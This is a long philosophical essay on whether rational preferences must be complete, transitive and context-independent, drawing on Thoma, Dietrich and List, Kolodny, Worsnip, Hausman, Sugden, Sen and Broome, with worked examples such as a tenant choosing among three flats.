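Thoma proposes to change what "preference" means. On the new account, the buyer prefers one boat to another if her own reasons, taken together, support choosing it over the other. These are reasons as she sees them, which depend on her beliefs and on which properties she finds desirable. Her preference is the judgement she would reach if she reasoned perfectly from them, whether or not she has reached it. The Choice Principle can stay as it is, since under this definition, choosing what she most prefers means choosing what her reasons support.

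This view makes preferential gaps rarer. For a judgementalist, the woman choosing between the army and the priesthood has a gap until she makes an overall judgement. For Thoma, she already prefers the priesthood if her attitudes to danger, prayer and family life together support it, even if she hasn't yet worked this out. She has a gap only if her reasons leave the matter open, for instance because her attitudes are vague. Her indifference to an extra £1,000 is some evidence of a gap, but she may not have finished thinking.

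The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes incomplete preferences that an agent could resolve in only one way, by learning or reflecting more, from those she could resolve in several ways or not at all. On Thoma's account, an agent already has a preference if reflecting on her reasons could lead her to only one answer.

The account also helps with an objection to completeness. The representation theorems require preferences over infinitely many options, because the options include every possible lottery over the prizes. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that nobody could have that many preferences, because each one takes up some of a finite mind, and that rationality can't require the impossible. But an agent's reasons might support a ranking of two lotteries that she will never think about. Thoma can therefore allow an agent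 to have infinitely many preferences without having infinitely many thoughts, although this doesn't show that the agent's reasons support a ranking in every case.

One drawback of the proposal is that people can be wrong about their own preferences, as can anyone who advises them, though Thoma thinks this is the right result. Another drawback is that preferences in this sense can't fail to track the agent's reasons, although judgements and choices can. Those who would rather keep the ordinary meaning of "preference" can state the same idea as a requirement that people rank options as their own desires and reasons support.

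Thoma still expects these rankings to satisfy the axioms. But whether they do depends on how attitudes to properties combine into a ranking of options, and Thoma admits that philosophers have said little about this.

### Three flats

Suppose a man is choosing between three flats and cares about low rent, size and light. Each desire puts the flats in a different order:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
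|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Light | C | A | B |

A simple way to combine these desires is to prefer the flat that does better on more of them. A beats B on rent and light, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and light. So he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is Condorcet's voting paradox with desires in place of voters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a similar example by Schumm, in which someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box has a nicer red ball than the second, the second a nicer green ball than the third, and the third a nicer blue ball than the first. In all other pairwise comparisons, balls of the same colour seem equally attractive. This also gives a cycle, but here the chooser's comparisons are already intransitive within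 each colour. For example, the chooser likes the first and third red balls equally, and the third and second equally, but likes the first more than the second. The tenant's ranking is transitive for each desire taken alone, and the cycle arises only when he combines them.

He could instead give each flat three points for coming first on a desire, two for coming second and one for coming third. If rent matters one and a half times as much to him as size or light, the scores are:

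| | Rent × 1.5 | Size | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 |

He now prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so his preferences are transitive. This is because he scores the flats, not because he gives rent extra weight. If he gave rent the same extra weight but still compared the flats in pairs, he would still prefer C to A, because size and light together would count for 2 and rent for 1.5. Scores can't produce a cycle because each flat has a single total, and the totals can be ranked from highest to lowest.

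A more cautious tenant might prefer one flat to another only if it were at least as good on every desire and better on at least one. None of the three flats meets this condition against any other, so he would have a gap between each pair. His preferences would be transitive but incomplete. The same three desires can therefore give a cycle, a complete ranking or no ranking at all, depending on how a tenant combines them.

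It is unclear what would make one way of combining the tenant's desires about flats better than another. If he wants to know whether his preferences should be transitive, it would be circular to choose scoring because it gives transitive preferences. The money pump gives him a separate reason to avoid the cycle, but that reason comes from what might happen to someone with such preferences, not from his desires about flats.

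The tenant's desires may still give him a reason to reject the pairwise method. Suppose A is £400 a month cheaper than C, while C is only slightly bigger and lighter. Comparing the flats in pairs still favours C, because it ignores the size of each advantage. If he cares how much he saves, this method leaves out something he regards as relevant, much as the man with the umbrella left out the rain.

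The points in the table leave it out too, because they depend only on the order of the flats. Scoring by order can also make his preferences violate context independence. Suppose the agent shows him a fourth flat, D, which is the most expensive and the darkest, and is bigger than A but smaller than B and C. D is worse than B in every way, so he has no reason to take it. But if he now gives four points for first place, three for second and so on, A scores 10 and B scores 10.5, so seeing D has made him prefer B to A. He could avoid this by scoring each flat on its actual rent, floor area and light instead of its rank.

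To do that, he needs to know how much extra rent he would pay for a larger or lighter flat. If he has a definite answer, his desires support a complete and transitive ranking. Otherwise, several answers may fit his desires equally well. Even with the simple points, A comes first if the weight on rent is above 1, and C comes first if it is below 1. If his desires permit weights both above and below 1, his preferences have a gap between A and C, and a set of utility functions represents them better than any single function does.

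Desires for particular outcomes do not settle what to do about risk either. Rhoda and Eulalie agreed on the value of every prize but ranked the gambles differently because they combined the possible outcomes in different ways. Someone who thinks preferences should track desires can defend independence only by showing that one of these ways better reflects what the agent cares about.

### Ranking combinations of properties

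Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, have a general model of how preferences arise from properties. At any given time, an agent focuses on some of the properties that the options might have. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. If M is the set of salient properties, then

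x ≽ y exactly when the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has.

For example, someone choosing a cake might care only about sweetness and health. She ranks a cake with both properties above one that is only healthy, a healthy one above one that is only sweet, and a sweet one above one that is neither. Her preferences then depend on what she is focusing on:

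| Salient properties | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | both, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
| Sweetness | the two sweet cakes, then the other two |
| Health | the two healthy cakes, then the other two |
| None | indifferent between all four |

A single weighing relation explains all four rows. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences fit such a model if they meet two conditions. First, the agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, when additional properties become salient, the agent's preference between two options that have none of them stays the same. The result holds provided that whenever two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can be salient on their own.

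Neither condition makes preferences transitive. Dietrich and List assume complete and transitive preferences for most of their discussion, but show that an agent has such preferences in a given state only if the weighing relation is complete and transitive over the combinations that the options present. If the tenant weighs combinations by counting advantages, his weighing relation will already contain the cycle. The model therefore supports the same conclusion as the example of the flats, that reasons yield orderly preferences if the agent weighs them in an orderly way.

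Adding up points also requires separability, which means that adding the same property to two combinations never changes which of them ranks higher. This can fail because, as Thoma notes, mahogany might suit one boat and look tacky on another. Thoma would count "mahogany on that design" as a further property with its own reason against it. This keeps the reasons accurate, but the buyer can no longer score mahogany with a fixed number of points alone.

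In Dietrich and List's (2013) *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, an agent's motivating reasons and weighing relation determine the agent's preferences. But motivating reasons needn't include everything the agent thinks relevant. Someone who cares about her health might forget about it when she sees a cake and go by sweetness alone. Her preference fits the model, but it doesn't track her reasons. A critic who thinks people ought to care about their health can also fault someone who has never cared about it. Requiring preferences to track the agent's own reasons is weaker than this critic's standard, but stronger than requiring only coherence.

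It is also hard to tell from someone's choices which properties are salient. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a person who chooses coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, we could also explain the choice by saying that only the colour of the cup was salient, although colour was not one of the person's reasons. Swapping the cups would help only if we could assume that the same properties were still salient. Dietrich and List leave the question of what makes a property salient to psychology.

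### Whether preferences reveal how strong desires are

The tenant needed to know how strongly he wanted low rent, space and light. If his preferences form a cycle, no utility function represents them, so decision theorists can't infer the strength of his desires from his preferences over lotteries the way they inferred a utility for Bangkok from the traveller's choices. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this method can fail even if he satisfies every axiom.

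A representation theorem may show that we can represent someone as maximising a certain utility function without showing that the function measures what the person wants. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but keeps his own preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers to keep her safe. His utilities under the theorem are the same as before, because they are derived only from his preferences.

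One might doubt that this could happen, because if Holmes always protects Adler, it is unclear what makes it true that he wants to endanger her. Meacham and Weisberg, drawing on work by David Christensen, answer that beliefs and desires are connected to much besides preferences. Beliefs and desires affect what people fear and what makes them angry, and emotions can also keep people from acting on them. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. So Holmes's desire might show in his disappointment whenever Adler escaped, although a complete separation between desire and preference is much stranger than a fear of cockroaches.

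To get from the theorem to real desires, we need a version of the Reality Condition, the assumption that the representation is true of the agent. Meacham and Weisberg consider reading this assumption as a claim about psychology or as a definition of "utility". If it is a claim about psychology, it concerns people who satisfy all the axioms, and we have no evidence about such people. Real people often violate the axioms. For example, they will often drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If the assumption is a definition, anyone who has utilities maximises them automatically, and anyone who violates the axioms has none to maximise. On either reading, the requirement to maximise utility does not imply that Jones should drink his whisky.

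Christensen suggests replacing the assumption with a norm: if you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm concerns only the order of a person's degrees of belief. Changing 0, 0.5 and 0.9 to −1, 0 and 8 preserves their order, so the norm doesn't determine which set of numbers is correct. Under a similar norm for desires, that people should prefer what they want more, the tenant would still have the order of the flats on each feature but no way to compare the distances between them.

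Preferences can still be evidence of desires. If the tenant would pay £100 a month for a lighter flat, that is a good sign of how much he wants light, though other things he feels and says could count against it. Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend expected utility as philosophers defend claims in ethics, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and comparing its advice with considered intuitions about cases.

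### Desires, choices and goodness

A follower of Hume might say that rational choice is just pursuing what one prefers, however one came to prefer it. Wedgwood argues that this view can't explain why preferences should satisfy the axioms, and considers what its defenders could mean by "preference".

Preferring one thing to another could mean liking it more. But likings are partial, and they conflict. A person can enjoy a friend's wit but dislike the friend's callousness, and so both like and dislike the friend's company. Someone can be drawn to the insights in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* but put off by its length. Wedgwood sees nothing irrational in this, but such likings don't put the options in a consistent order. An "all-things-considered desire" might do so, but Wedgwood thinks it would have to come from reasoning, which would make it more like a choice or a judgement.

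Suppose that preferring A to B is a conditional choice to count A and not B as acceptable if either is to count as acceptable. Wedgwood tests this definition on the two careers. When the woman can choose only between the ordinary army career and the priesthood, both are acceptable. When the army also offers the better-paid career, the ordinary one is no longer acceptable, but the priesthood still is. So on this definition she prefers the priesthood to the ordinary army career only when the better-paid one is available. She has done nothing unreasonable, but no fixed utilities can represent her preferences in both situations.

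The remaining possibility is that preferences are judgements of value, as Bradley holds. Wedgwood points out that these can't simply be beliefs about which option is better. Suppose the tenant is 51 per cent confident that A is slightly better than B, but thinks that otherwise A has dangerous wiring and is far worse. He should choose B, although he thinks A is probably better, because he expects more goodness from B when he averages over the possibilities. If preferring A to B means expecting more goodness from A, his preferences will automatically satisfy transitivity and independence, as long as his degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

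But Wedgwood thinks this makes preference and utility redundant, because the agent's expectations of goodness already determine which choices are rational. One could also guarantee the axioms by defining the preferred option as the one expected to yield more money, but then no rational person would pay more for insurance than its expected payout. A definition that guarantees the axioms must still pick out something that ought to guide choice. Wedgwood believes that a certain kind of goodness ought to guide choice, and concludes that rational people maximise expected goodness instead of satisfying their preferences.

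Thoma can accept some of this, since the attitudes to properties in Thoma's account can be judgements of value, and partial attitudes may conflict before the agent weighs them. The disagreement with Humeans is over whether this weighing must aim at some real goodness or only at what the agent wants on balance. This matters less for the axioms than one might expect. Expected goodness is transitive because Wedgwood assumes that the agent can assign each option a degree of goodness under each possibility, just as the tenant's scores are transitive because each flat has a total. Wedgwood also follows the philosopher James Joyce in allowing that some goods have no common measure, and that someone who believes this may rationally have no preference between them. If the tenant believes this about light and rent, he has no single figure for the goodness of each flat, so expected goodness cannot give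 him a complete ranking.

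## The view that the axioms have no authority of their own

Thoma and Wedgwood both begin with the considerations in favor of each option, and on their accounts preferences are orderly only if those considerations combine in an orderly way. Niko Kolodny goes further in "Why Be Rational?" (2005). He asks whether people have any reason to keep their attitudes coherent, apart from their reasons for each attitude, and he can't find one. If he is right, the fact that someone's preferences violate an axiom is not in itself a reason to change them.

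A separate doubt comes from economics, where assumptions like the axioms can be useful for modelling shoppers even if rationality doesn't require shoppers to satisfy them. Someone can have this doubt and still believe that incoherence is a fault, or agree with Kolodny and still find the axioms useful for predicting what people buy.

### Reasons to be coherent

The professor who prefers post A to B, B to C and C to A might ask why he should give up any of these preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have suggested that coherence might be necessary for being an agent at all, for governing oneself, or for being intelligible to other people. None of these answers fits the professor well, because he acts, he has a settled view about rank and pay, and anybody who hears that view will understand each of his choices.

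Other philosophers say that the irrationality of a cycle is itself a reason to avoid it and needs no further support. But Kolodny finds it fetishistic to care about coherence for its own sake. Coherence would also be odd for the professor to consider, since he chooses between posts by thinking about salaries and titles, not about how well a preference would match his others.

A reason to be coherent might have strange consequences too. The man in the earlier example prefers staking his savings on a horse to buying shares, and buying shares to using a deposit account. If transitivity has narrow scope and people have reason to obey it, he has a reason to prefer the horse to the deposit account just because he has these two preferences, one of them foolish. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The wide-scope reading seems to prevent it, because he can also comply by dropping the foolish preference.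 But Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that the problem comes back if a reason to do something is also a reason to take any effective means of doing it. Preferring the horse to the deposit account is one way for the man to become coherent, so he would have some reason to prefer it. Some defenders of wide scope answer by rejecting this principle about means.

Kolodny still has to explain why a cycle looks like a mistake. In papers from 2007 and 2008, he suggests that people with incoherent attitudes usually lack good reason for at least one of them. For example, nobody has evidence that supports both believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't. A person who believes both therefore lacks good reason for at least one of the beliefs, which explains the mistake without appealing to a rule against contradiction. Similarly, if two clocks in a house show different times, at least one of them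 is wrong. The fault is in the time it shows, and setting one clock by the other may leave both wrong.

Suppose a preference between two posts is supported only if the preferred post is better for the professor. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, so nothing supports his preference for C over A. Whatever the facts about the posts, they can support at most two of his three preferences. He should look at the posts again and drop the preference that has no support. Dropping a different one would also make him coherent, but he would still hold the unsupported preference.

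This explanation assumes that "better than" can't form a cycle. Larry Temkin and a few other philosophers deny this, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. The professor could say the same about rank and pay. If he and Temkin are right, there may be reasons for all three preferences, and Kolodny has no objection to the cycle.

### When every preference has support

Critics of Kolodny's explanation point to attitudes that are each reasonable but incoherent together. In the encyclopedia's example, you could reasonably go to the supermarket today or stay at home, and you know that going requires getting on your bike now. You have adequate reasons to intend to go, to believe that you need the bike, and, since you needn't go, not to intend to get on it. But combining all three still seems irrational.

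The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose the woman choosing between the army and the priesthood has such different reasons for each that she may reasonably prefer either, and that an extra £1,000 for the army career doesn't change this. She may then prefer the ordinary army career to the priesthood, and the priesthood to the better-paid army career. She certainly has reason to prefer the better-paid army career to the ordinary one. If she has all three preferences, they form a cycle, although her reasons don't forbid any one of them.

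Kolodny and others answer the supermarket example by saying that once you intend to go, you have a new reason to get on the bike. The equivalent reply for the woman would be that preferring the army to the priesthood gives her a reason to keep ranking them that way when the pay goes up. But then having a preference would itself be a reason to keep it, which is uncomfortably close to bootstrapping.

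A second reply is that her reasons permit neither preference, and that she ought to have a preferential gap. This removes the counterexample, but it implies that a woman is at fault for preferring the army if she simply finds herself drawn to it and nothing settles the matter. One could instead point to the disadvantages of incoherence, as Benjamin Kiesewetter does when he says that people who don't take the means to their ends tend to waste resources. For cyclic preferences, the disadvantage is being open to a money pump. But Gustafsson uses the pump to show that cyclic preferences are irrational even for people who will never meet an exploiter, and the risk of harm would give such people only a very weak reason to avoid them.

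I think the careers example shows that Kolodny has not fully explained what is wrong with cycles. Transitivity is still useful on his account, because a person who notices a cycle in her preferences has grounds to suspect a mistake. His account doesn't support completeness in this way, because there is nothing to correct when the woman's reasons don't favour either career and she has no preference. Independence would have to follow from the reasons for preferring one gamble to another, and Rhoda and Eulalie disagree about those reasons.

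### Can people reason with preferences?

John Broome raises a different difficulty in *Reasoning with Preferences?* (2006). He asks whether people can use reasoning to satisfy the requirements of rationality on their preferences. They can often do this with other requirements, such as the apparent requirement to intend the means they believe necessary to an end they intend.

Someone might reason, "It is raining. If it is raining, the match is off. So the match is off." By accepting the first two sentences, which are about the world, they come to believe the third. Someone might also reason, "I prefer tea to coffee, and I prefer coffee to water, so I prefer tea to water." This reasoning is about the speaker's own preferences, and it ends in a belief about them. That belief may be false, and holding it doesn't make the speaker prefer tea to water.

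The speaker could say instead that tea is better than coffee and coffee better than water, so tea is better than water. This is good reasoning, but it uses beliefs about what is better, and it works because of what "better" means. If people can reason only in this way, rational requirements may apply to their beliefs about goodness and not to their preferences. A demand that nobody could meet by thinking would be more like a standard of good health than one of rationality.

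Dietrich and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that people can reason with preferences, and ask how much such reasoning would achieve. In their model, a person reasons by starting from attitudes they already have and adding another according to a rule. They find that reasoning this way can bring a person to satisfy closedness requirements, but not consistency or completeness requirements.

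The professor's case shows why. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He infers A over C from the first two preferences, B over A from the last two, and C over B from the third and first. He now prefers each post to both of the others. He has followed the rule, but his preferences are less consistent than when he started, because the rule only adds preferences. The woman with the two careers has the opposite problem, because she has no preferences from which to infer one between the army and the priesthood.

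Staras (2019), a doctoral thesis that develops the same model, treats reasoning as conscious, explicit and guided by rules, and concludes that such reasoning can satisfy some but not all of the requirements on rational preferences. People must meet the others less deliberately, if at all. Savage's experience with his own cycle seems to be an example, since he found that he no longer held one of the preferences, rather than inferring that he should drop it.

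If rationality required only what explicit reasoning can deliver, it could require the professor to draw further conclusions from his cyclic preferences but not to give them up. That seems backwards, since a ban on cycles is more plausible than any demand to form new preferences. So even if people can't reason their way out of cyclic preferences, having them may still be irrational.

### A defence of structural rationality

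Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) defends the idea that incoherence is a fault in its own right. Worsnip calls a set of attitudes incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who held them all and was fully aware of it would be disposed to revise at least one. On his view, structural rationality forbids such sets. For example, a woman might say that she intends to go shopping today and knows that she must leave now to do so, but not intend to leave now. If she is fully aware of all this and feels no inclination to change anything, we might doubt that she really intends to go shopping.

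Bradley applies this to the axioms in a review of the book. Completeness is not a requirement, because many people see the gaps in their preferences clearly and are not disposed to fill them. Transitivity is a requirement only in that it forbids cycles. If you prefer x to y and y to z, you must not also prefer z to x, but you need not form a preference between x and z. People often take transitivity to require preferring x to z. Worsnip explains this by the context in which they deliberate. If you hold the first two preferences fixed and have to rank x and z, preferring x is the only coherent answer.

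Worsnip also responds to Kolodny's complaint that coherence has no place in deliberation, arguing that people should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate (Daoust 2023). So the professor should rule out keeping all three preferences and consider which to give up. He can decide that by looking at salaries and titles. Coherence helps determine the question he considers, but it gives him no reason to give up any particular preference.

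A philosopher who agrees with Temkin may be fully aware that her preferences are cyclic and have no wish to change them. Worsnip would have to say either that she doesn't really have those preferences or that they aren't incoherent. The claim that she must have some hidden disposition to revise them would be hard to verify. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar worry about people who accept contradictory beliefs because they reject classical logic.

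There is also some doubt about which combinations of attitudes Worsnip's test forbids. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the account may make it incoherent to believe p and that if p then q, without believing q. Many philosophers think coherence can't require this, since people would have to clutter their minds with trivial conclusions. A similar worry applies to someone who prefers x to y and y to z but has no preference between x and z. Most people would probably prefer x to z as soon as they thought about it. If that disposition is part of having the other two preferences, the test forbids some missing preferences as well as cyclic ones.

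Worsnip's test gives independence little support. Rhoda can calculate the value of every gamble, see exactly where her preferences differ from Eulalie's, and feel no pressure to change them. Unless her preferences are unstable in some way she has missed, they are not incoherent in Worsnip's sense. He therefore gives the ban on cycles an authority that Kolodny denies it, but expected utility theory needs much more than that ban.

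### Idealisations of human choice

Hausman's doubts about the axioms have nothing to do with whether coherence matters. Economists take a preference to be a total evaluation, one that includes everything that influences choice apart from beliefs and constraints. Hausman argues that if people had complete, transitive and context-independent preferences of this kind, they would have to rank whole states of the world. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and how likely the second scoop is to drip on his suit. (Thoma infers from this that preferences in decision theory are not mental attitudes, which Hausman denies.)

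The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of options. A buyer choosing among four cars has six pairs to compare. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish over a million states of the world, which form about 550 billion pairs. Judging one pair a second would take more than 17,000 years. A car buyer could save time by scoring each feature instead, but Jack's second scoop has no fixed score because its value depends on so much else. Hausman allows that someone with remarkably finely tuned gut feelings might have a ranking of all these states. It is much more plausible that nobody has one, and that economists who assume complete and transitive preferences are exaggerating something that is roughly true when the options are few and the setting is fixed.

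On this view, the success of an economic model is not evidence that people ought to satisfy the axioms everywhere. But it doesn't follow that they have no such obligation, and Hausman treats the axioms as a partial theory of rationality. The size of the task hardly excuses a car buyer whose preferences among just four cars form a cycle.

### Whether economists need to say what preferences are

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects both Hausman's claim that economists take preferences to be total comparative evaluations and his claim that they are right to do so. Angner argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. Some of those who shaped the subject after the Second World War treated preference as a primitive term and refused to explain where preferences come from. Angner also objects that cognitive science has discredited the idea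 that people form such demanding evaluations.

Hausman replies that he never thought people could form them. He calls an evaluation total if it leaves nothing out, even if it rests on a whim or would collapse as soon as the person thought about it. He grants that economists such as Paul Samuelson tried to do without subjective attitudes, but argues that economists need them in practice. To explain how people vote, for example, an economist needs to know which candidate they would like to win, and no single voter gets to choose the winner.

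Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, offers a reason why economists avoid the question. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. They make the same choice but have different preferences, so preferences can't simply be choices. These dispositions can have very different causes in a person, an animal or a committee. Economists who want a theory that covers all of these therefore have good reason not to tie it to human psychology.

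Hausman accepts that this makes Guala's concept more general than his own. The generality matters for the axioms because a committee can have cyclic preferences even when each member's ranking is transitive, as in Condorcet's paradox. One can describe the cycle and predict what the committee will do without deciding whether anyone has been irrational.

If Angner is right, economists can use the axioms without taking any view on what is at fault when someone violates them. A philosopher who says that people ought to satisfy the axioms needs such a view, because a cycle of judgements about what is better looks like a contradiction, while a cycle of dispositions may be just a fact about how someone behaves. Angner's argument doesn't refute the philosopher's claim, but it does mean that economists' use of the word "preference" doesn't support it.

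### Consistency as something people owe

Robert Sugden has criticised consistency as a norm for several decades. In 1982, he and Graham Loomes proposed regret theory, on which people choosing between gambles consider how they would feel if the other one had paid more. Suppose that a ball is equally likely to be red, white or blue:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | £30 | £20 | £10 |
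| G | £20 | £10 | £30 |
| H | £10 | £30 | £20 |

Suppose also that missing out on £20 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on £10. Taking F instead of G risks missing out on £20 if the ball is blue, while taking G instead of F risks missing out on only £10, if it is red or white. A person who wants to avoid regret will therefore prefer G to F and, for the same reason, H to G and F to H. Loomes and Sugden saw nothing irrational in taking regret into account. Their opponents can try to remove the cycle by including the regret in the description of each outcome, which raises the question of when two outcomes are the same.

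In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that people don't have to justify their preferences to economists, and he rejects the idea that everyone has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences. He judges economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get what they want, whether or not those wants are consistent. He imagines someone who regards all their choices, past and future, as their own, and who doesn't see a change of mind as an error for somebody else to correct. On this view, the professor who pays the dean £3 and gets back the post he started with got what he wanted at every step, and could have stopped at any time.

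This is a good argument against a government that wants to overrule people because their choices are inconsistent. It is weaker against Savage, who wanted to police only his own decisions. Nobody owes anyone consistent beliefs either, but a person with contradictory beliefs is still wrong about something. And the professor may be annoyed about the £3 without thinking he has wronged anybody.

People who decide on behalf of others sometimes owe them consistency. If a doctor allocating one kidney ranks patient A above B, B above C, and C above A, and she compares them two at a time, the order of the comparisons will determine who gets it. The patients can reasonably complain about that because they are entitled to fair treatment, but no one has a similar claim on how the doctor ranks her own holidays.

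### Ideals and people who fall short of them

Defenders of the axioms can accept what Hausman says about human limits. They may say that contradictions are still mistakes even though nobody's beliefs are fully consistent. In the same way, an ideal of preference can bind people who will never live up to it.

This is a fair answer to anyone who argues that the axioms can't be norms because people violate them, but it gives no reason to think that they are norms. Economists justify an idealisation by what it helps them explain, and a model with perfectly orderly shoppers may explain a lot even if real shoppers have no duty to become more orderly. People have a further reason to follow logic, which is that contradictory beliefs can't all be true, and defenders of the axioms need to offer a comparable reason to follow them.

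The comparison also works better for some axioms than for others. Anyone can comply with a ban on cycles, if only by having few preferences, but finding every cycle can be very hard. A person who ranked 1,000 options in pairs would have over 166 million groups of three to check. Philosophers already make allowances for contradictions that are very hard to detect, and some say that a person is irrational only if they recognise the inconsistency. If we make the same allowance for cycles, the ban still applies to the professor, who can see all three of his preferences.

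Completeness is harder to defend this way. Nobody can rank everything, so a defender might require people to rank only the options they have considered and care about. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a ranking of every lottery over the prizes, so this weaker requirement wouldn't be enough to support it. The requirement would also be too demanding for the woman choosing between the army and the priesthood, who has considered her options carefully and still has no preference.

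She might try to get closer to the ideal by tossing a coin for each preference she lacks. Suppose she tosses once to rank the ordinary army career against the priesthood, and again to rank the better-paid army career against the priesthood. There is a one in four chance that she ends up preferring the ordinary army career to the priesthood and the priesthood to the better-paid army career. Since she already prefers the better-paid army career to the ordinary one, her preferences among the three careers are then complete but cyclic. Before the tosses, she could have refused the recruiter's trades without going against any preference, but now someone can use Gustafsson's upfront pump on her.

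## Whether preferences may vary with context

Good manners are enough to break context independence, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A bowl of fruit reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it. The guest would like the apple but politely takes nothing. If the bowl arrives with two apples, the guest takes one. Write a and b for the apples, n for taking nothing, and C for what the guest chooses from a menu. Then

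C({a, n}) = n, but C({a, b, n}) = a.

Economists usually rule this out with a condition called contraction consistency. It requires that if you choose an option from a menu, you still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The guest violates this condition by choosing a from the longer menu but not when b is removed.

Few people would call the guest irrational. The same choices would be baffling in someone who cared only about eating apples, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether the chooser is irrational. Sen concludes that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without considering the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In another essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (1995), he argues that the idea is bizarre.

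Menus can also carry information. In a 1957 example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but orders the steak when the menu also includes frog's legs, because a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook. This switch is consistent with expected utility theory, because the diner ranks good steak above chicken and chicken above bad steak throughout, and only the diner's opinion of the cook has changed.

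Neither excuse applies to the tenant who preferred flat A to flat B until he saw flat D. He learned nothing about A or B from seeing D, and living in A would be the same whether or not D was on the market. His preference changed only because of the way he added up points. This looks like a mistake, and context independence is attractive because it rules out such mistakes. But it is hard to state the requirement so that it rules out the tenant's change of preference and still allows the guest's.

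### Describing the apple differently

A defender of context independence can say that taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. The guest ranks taking an apple and leaving one first, taking no apple second, and taking the last apple third, and keeps this ranking from one dinner to the next. Economists do the same when they treat having bread when there is butter in the house as a different option from having bread when there is none.

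The same method can repair transitivity. John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, since he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. His preferences form a cycle, although he has a sensible explanation for each of them. If we split staying at home into two options, the cycle disappears, and he has this ranking from best to worst:

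1. Home, without cowardice
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, out of cowardice

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that redescribing options by their context can make it too easy to count cyclic preferences as transitive. Herb wants to buy shares in a car company, and his only aim is a good return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He says he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb can therefore make his preferences transitive by counting these as different options, with "Fiat instead of Renault" at the top of his list and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" at the bottom.

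Without some limit on how outcomes may be described, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences, because anyone with a cycle can remove it by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If x is split into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z", the preferences no longer form a cycle.

Independence faces the same problem. People with Allais's preferences can say that winning nothing is worse with gamble B than with D, because with B they would regret having turned down a certain £1m. Suppose that winning nothing, £1m and £5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and that winning nothing with this regret has a utility of −2. The expected utilities are then 1 for A, 0.99 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.12 for D, so a person who maximises expected utility will prefer A to B and D to C. The regret may well be real, but if people may add such a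 feeling whenever they need one, independence rules out nothing either. Filipović notes that continuity has the same problem.

Completeness is an exception, because splitting an option adds more pairs to rank and never fills a gap in someone's preferences. Maurice now has to compare mountaineering with staying at home without cowardice, although he can never choose between them, because staying at home is cowardly whenever he could go mountaineering. So using finer descriptions to save transitivity makes completeness harder to satisfy.

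### Broome's limit on descriptions

Broome answers that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also states this principle as a rational requirement to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Herb would then have to be indifferent between Fiat instead of Renault and Fiat instead of Volkswagen. He could no longer put one at the top of his list and the other at the bottom, and his preferences would again violate transitivity.

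The principle also gives sensible results in the other cases. The guest may treat taking the last apple as a separate outcome, since it deprives somebody else of the apple. Maurice may treat staying at home as two different outcomes if refusing the mountains really would be cowardly. But the tenant may not treat flat A as a different flat just because D is also available.

But the axioms were supposed to be structural requirements, which apply whatever the agent's aims are. Under Broome's principle, an observer who sees Maurice's three preferences has to decide whether refusing to climb a mountain is cowardly and whether cowardice matters. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that whether it is rational to prefer one outcome to another depends on a substantive theory of rationality. Broome accepts this. He thinks it refutes moderate followers of Hume, who hold that a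 set of preferences can be inconsistent but no preference is irrational in itself.

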